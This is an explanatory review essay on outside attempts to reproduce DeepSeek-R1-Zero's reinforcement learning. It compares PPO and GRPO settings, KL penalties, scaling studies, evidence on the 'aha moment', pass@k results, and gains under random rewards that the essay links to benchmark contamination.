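PPO gives each token its own advantage, and λ sets how much that advantage depends on the predictions of PPO's second model, the value model. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token between it and the token being adjusted, leaving only 0.6% after 100 tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the early ones get almost all of their signal from the value model's predictions. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction, which is very close to GRPO's reward minus the group average.

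Hu and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95. At 1, training rewards rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At 0.95, they rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer lengths became unstable. DeepSeek later published a similar test in the expanded *DeepSeek-R1* paper, using a 16-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it with λ = 1.

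Hu and colleagues did not run GRPO themselves, and DeepSeek's test covers only one fairly small model and one benchmark, so PPO and GRPO could still differ at R1's scale. But DeepSeek has always argued for GRPO mainly on cost. The January report says that DeepSeek chose it to reduce training costs, because PPO also uses a value model that is usually about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek added with its later test that PPO needs more tuning. Both claims fit the outside evidence.

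### The KL penalty

Many replicators dropped the KL penalty. The penalty comes from training on human preferences, where a learned reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule-based reward does not have this weakness. *DAPO* argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Neither group tested the effect of removing the penalty on its own.

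Hu and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with a KL term in the loss, as in GRPO, one with a KL penalty in the reward, as in standard PPO, and one with neither. The version with neither had the highest average score on three benchmarks, and both forms of the penalty slowed training.

DeepSeek kept the penalty but weakened it, using a coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. It also periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek agrees that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

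That report also corrects the way DeepSeek estimates the drift. For each token, GRPO used $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the token's probability in the reference copy divided by its probability in the current model. Both DeepSeekMath and the expanded R1 report call this estimate unbiased. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the estimate is correct on average if the current model wrote the tokens. But training uses the estimate's gradient to change the weights, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that this gradient is biased when the estimate is part of the loss, as it is in GRPO.

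*DeepSeek-V3.2* fixes this by multiplying the estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 in the reference copy to 0.0001, and the model has only just written it, the old estimate pulls the token back up with a strength of 999, and the corrected one with a strength of 6.9. Even when multiplied by R1-Zero's small coefficient, the old pull is about 1, as strong as the advantage of a correct answer when half the sampled answers to a question are correct. DeepSeek says such pulls made updates noisy and training unstable, but does not say whether they affected R1. Groups that had dropped the penalty avoided the problem.

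### A larger study, and the role of software

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger set of comparisons, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They started from GRPO with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty, and changed one choice at a time on an 8-billion-parameter model. To estimate how fast each version learned and where it would level off, they fitted a curve to its success rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics questions. Identical runs leveled off within about 0.02 of each other.

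Some of the most debated choices made little difference. Performance was similar whether the researchers divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all, so the difficulty bias may not matter much in practice. Varying the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 also had almost no effect when the total per batch stayed the same. DAPO's token weighting performed best of the three methods compared, though the researchers conclude that such choices mostly affect efficiency.

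The length limit and the loss function mattered more. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved final performance, so Zeng and colleagues' limit of 8,192 may have held their 32B model back. Two newer loss functions did much better than DAPO's. The one the researchers preferred, CISPO, caps the weight of a token whose probability has changed a lot but still trains on it, whereas ordinary clipping excludes it from the update. CISPO's advantage fits DeepSeek's finding that a tight clip ratio hurts performance.

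Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. Labs usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and rounding differences between the two give the same token slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio $\rho$. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated final success rate from 0.52 to 0.61.

The effects of these changes are not additive. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings and then reversed them one at a time, most reversals barely changed final performance. Returning to DAPO's loss, for example, mainly slowed learning. A change that fixes one group's run may therefore do little for another's. Their training included supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not fully apply to zero RL.

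Training R1 carries a further software risk because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the generating and training programs can choose different parts for the same token, which destabilizes training. DeepSeek has forced these choices to match since a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, two months after R1's release, and describes this as crucial. The outside runs at 32 billion parameters and below used models without this design, so they could not show whether repeating R1's training at full size would lead to the same problem.

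## Whether the "aha moment" came from the training

DeepSeek's most famous claim about R1-Zero is that reinforcement learning alone taught it to stop and rethink its work. The claim has three parts. There is fairly good evidence that this kind of reflection increased during training, but only weak evidence that it appeared suddenly, and most of the evidence is against reinforcement learning having created it from nothing.

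### DeepSeek's evidence

The original "aha moment" is a passage that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote while working on the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. After several lines of algebra, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. The second attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did, and *DeepSeek-R1* cuts off the excerpt before the model reaches a solution, so readers cannot tell whether the rethinking helped. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, complains that "qualitative cherry-picking" of celebrated successes like this one often hides messier statistics.

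DeepSeek later published counts of reflective words in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Three experts listed ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however". The total count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

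DeepSeek calls the overall rise "gradual", so its case for a sudden change depends on the spike in "wait" alone. A changed setting could also explain the timing of that spike. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it says answer length and accuracy both jumped as a result. Longer answers contain more of most words, and a higher limit also gives a model room to start over. DeepSeek does not mention the new limit when it discusses "wait". It also describes R1-Zero's growing thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the new limit made answers longer.

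Longer answers could also explain the 5- to 7-fold rise in reflective words, because DeepSeek plots total counts and does not say that it adjusted them for length. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions and found that both correct and incorrect answers were about eight times as long after training. If DeepSeek counted words in similar answers, reflective words became somewhat rarer relative to the amount of text, though this comparison is rough because DeepSeek does not say which questions it used. The increase in "wait" is more convincing, because a word that was almost absent before training would still be rare if answers had only become eight times as long.

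### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning created the behavior, base models should not show it. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this within weeks of R1's release. They gave several base models 500 MATH questions, collected 40,000 answers from each model at a range of temperatures, and searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it often appears without real reflection.

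Qwen2.5 models used these phrases most often, DeepSeek-Math-7B used some, and Llama-3.1-8B used none. Much of the reflection was useless, however. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the phrases appeared in wrong answers, and in some cases a Qwen model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues tested R1-Zero's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which their earlier post had not covered. They looked for self-reflection with a keyword search and a check by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and report that the base model produced "a decent amount of self-reflections". In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula. The researchers' measure is generous, since a question counted if even one of its eight answers contained reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but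 the behavior clearly existed before the reinforcement learning began.

DeepSeek's later account is compatible with this. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* says the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", because its training text contained so much mathematics and code. The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could identify and strengthen the good ones. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the stronger claim that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

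### What changes during training

Reinforcement learning could still turn a rare behavior into a common one. To look for this in their ten zero-RL runs, Zeng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the reasoning in answers to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. They preferred this to counting keywords, which they consider only weakly related to real reflection. The labels covered verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), enumeration (working through the possible cases) and subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps).

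| Base model | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Subgoal setting rose 4- to 5-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | All four behaviors changed little from a high starting level |
| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B | Enumeration and verification rose 3- to 4-fold from a low level |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% |
| Mistral-7B | All four behaviors stayed rare |

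Several early replications reported an "aha moment" in small models when answers grew longer. Longer answers are poor evidence of one, because the larger Qwen models' answers also grew longer with little change in behavior. Some of the growth may also come from the length bias in GRPO. The Mistral-Small-24B run is the best outside evidence in DeepSeek's favor, since reflection went from very rare to common when only correct answers were rewarded.

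Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why some models benefit more than others from reinforcement learning. They used TinyZero's code to train Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen already verified and backtracked much more often than Llama before training.

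To find out whether this difference mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display such behaviors. After this priming, reinforcement learning improved Llama about as much as Qwen. Solutions with the right behaviors but wrong answers worked equally well, while solutions with blank or filler text in place of the reasoning left Llama at 30–35%. Llama had therefore lacked the behaviors themselves, and neither extra text nor correct answers could explain its improvement.

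Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that already appear in successful answers. The Mistral result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because "nearly 0%" could include a few cases. Zeng and colleagues generated 8,192 answers per round of training, so a behavior that occurred in one answer in a thousand would have appeared about eight times each round. Training could then have reinforced it whenever the answer was correct.

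The reward scheme can also make a gradual process look sudden. In their February post, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward of 0 for an unreadable answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 1 for a correct one. Up to step 88, the model mostly learned to format its answers and finish within the length limit, so its answers became shorter. It then began to earn the larger reward by making more attempts at each puzzle, and their length surged. Someone looking only at the length curve could take this turning point for an "aha moment", although the base model was retrying before training.

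### Whether rethinking improves answers

More reflection is useful only if it leads to more correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on R1-Zero itself by sampling 100 answers to each question that had prompted some reflection, then comparing the accuracy of answers with and without it. For nearly half of the questions, answers with reflection were no more accurate, which is close to what one would expect if reflection made no difference.

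d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, ran a much larger study, with more than a million answers. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o then identified answers in which the model changed its approach partway through. Such shifts occurred in about 6% of answers and did not become more common with training.

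For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time and answers without one 16.4% of the time. This gap is misleading because more than 80% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In the more informative mathematics results, answers with a shift were about 8 percentage points less accurate than answers to the same problem without one. This does not show that rethinking does harm, since a model may change its approach mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

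The study also provides little evidence about training on the scale of R1-Zero. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their mathematics scores rose by only 4 to 8 points. The researchers also tested R1, but they report shift rates of 0.25% or less in the text and 4.96% in a table. The same table puts R1's accuracy on MATH-500 at about 54% when the model did not change its approach. R1-Zero, an earlier and rougher model, reached about 90% even on the hardest level of MATH in DeepSeek's own tests, so R1 was probably not working normally in this study.

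In a further experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the model each question a second time with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and about twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Prompting small models to rethink can therefore help them, even if their spontaneous changes of approach seldom do.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

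The argument about reflection is part of a wider one about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

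An invented example with two questions shows how training can raise pass@1 and still lower pass@k:

| | Success rate, question A | Success rate, question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Their mathematics tests covered several outside replications, including Zeng and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models, the 7-billion-parameter Dr. GRPO model and DAPO's 32B model. The trained models were better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128.

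Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 12% chance of finding the right one in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME questions that the base model had solved. For five of the six questions they could judge clearly, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The sample is small, but they found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

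They also showed that a base model assigned fairly high probability to the answers its trained version wrote, which suggests that training mostly made existing lines of reasoning more likely. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs beat its base model at every *k* they tested, so distillation had probably taught it methods that the base model lacked.

Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B and reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every *k* up to 128. The two results are compatible, because Yue and colleagues did not test this model. Mistral-Small-24B rarely reflected before training, so it may have had more to gain than Qwen. The base model might also catch up with more than 128 attempts.

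Longer training may matter too. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the company's earlier method, ProRL, showed that prolonged reinforcement learning could expand the range of problems a model can solve. After thousands of steps, though, the gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to fall. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million answers, probably several times as many as Zeng and colleagues used for any of their models. Yue and colleagues' results may therefore not apply to R1-Zero, which they did not compare with DeepSeek-V3-Base.

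The distinction matters less for most users than for DeepSeek's claim. The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (the January version gave 71.0%). That is a large practical improvement even if the base model could have solved the same questions in hundreds of attempts, because a user without the answer key would not know which attempt to trust.

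### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

A more serious problem for the outside replications is that some Qwen models improve even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

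One explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it filled in the rest correctly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If the model has memorized many of the problems, almost any training that brings out that material could raise its score.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests the contamination explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorized. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. With correct rewards, the model could beat its best result from 16 attempts before training. These results support the contamination explanation, and they are also good evidence that correct rewards can teach Qwen something.

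Contamination may be only part of the explanation. Random rewards favor no particular answer on average, but clipping can still push the model slightly toward what it already tends to write. One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math is to solve problems in the style of computer code, which may work well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The paper also rejects contamination as an explanation for its own results, because its training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument is weak because the list may be incomplete and the test questions could have leaked separately.

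*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the effect is not unique to Qwen. It reports training an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. Results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. The instruction apparently prompted useful behavior that the models already had, and some of the random updates strengthened it.

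This weakens replications that rely on Qwen2.5 and older benchmarks. Gains on MATH-500 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which include some of the results from Zeng and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, are the least reliable. The 32B runs that matched DeepSeek on AIME 2024 are also open to doubt, as is DeepSeek's own run on the same base model, because that competition took place before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. R1-Zero has a similar problem because DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on text up to July 2024, months after AIME 2024, although DeepSeek tried to filter out test questions.

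Other results are more convincing. TinyZero's Countdown puzzles were easy to generate afresh, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain its success. Mistral-Small-24B improved without Qwen's particular advantages, though its AIME score stayed low. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 36.0 on AIME 2025, a competition held after its base model was released. That score is the strongest evidence that an outside group obtained real gains at 32 billion parameters.
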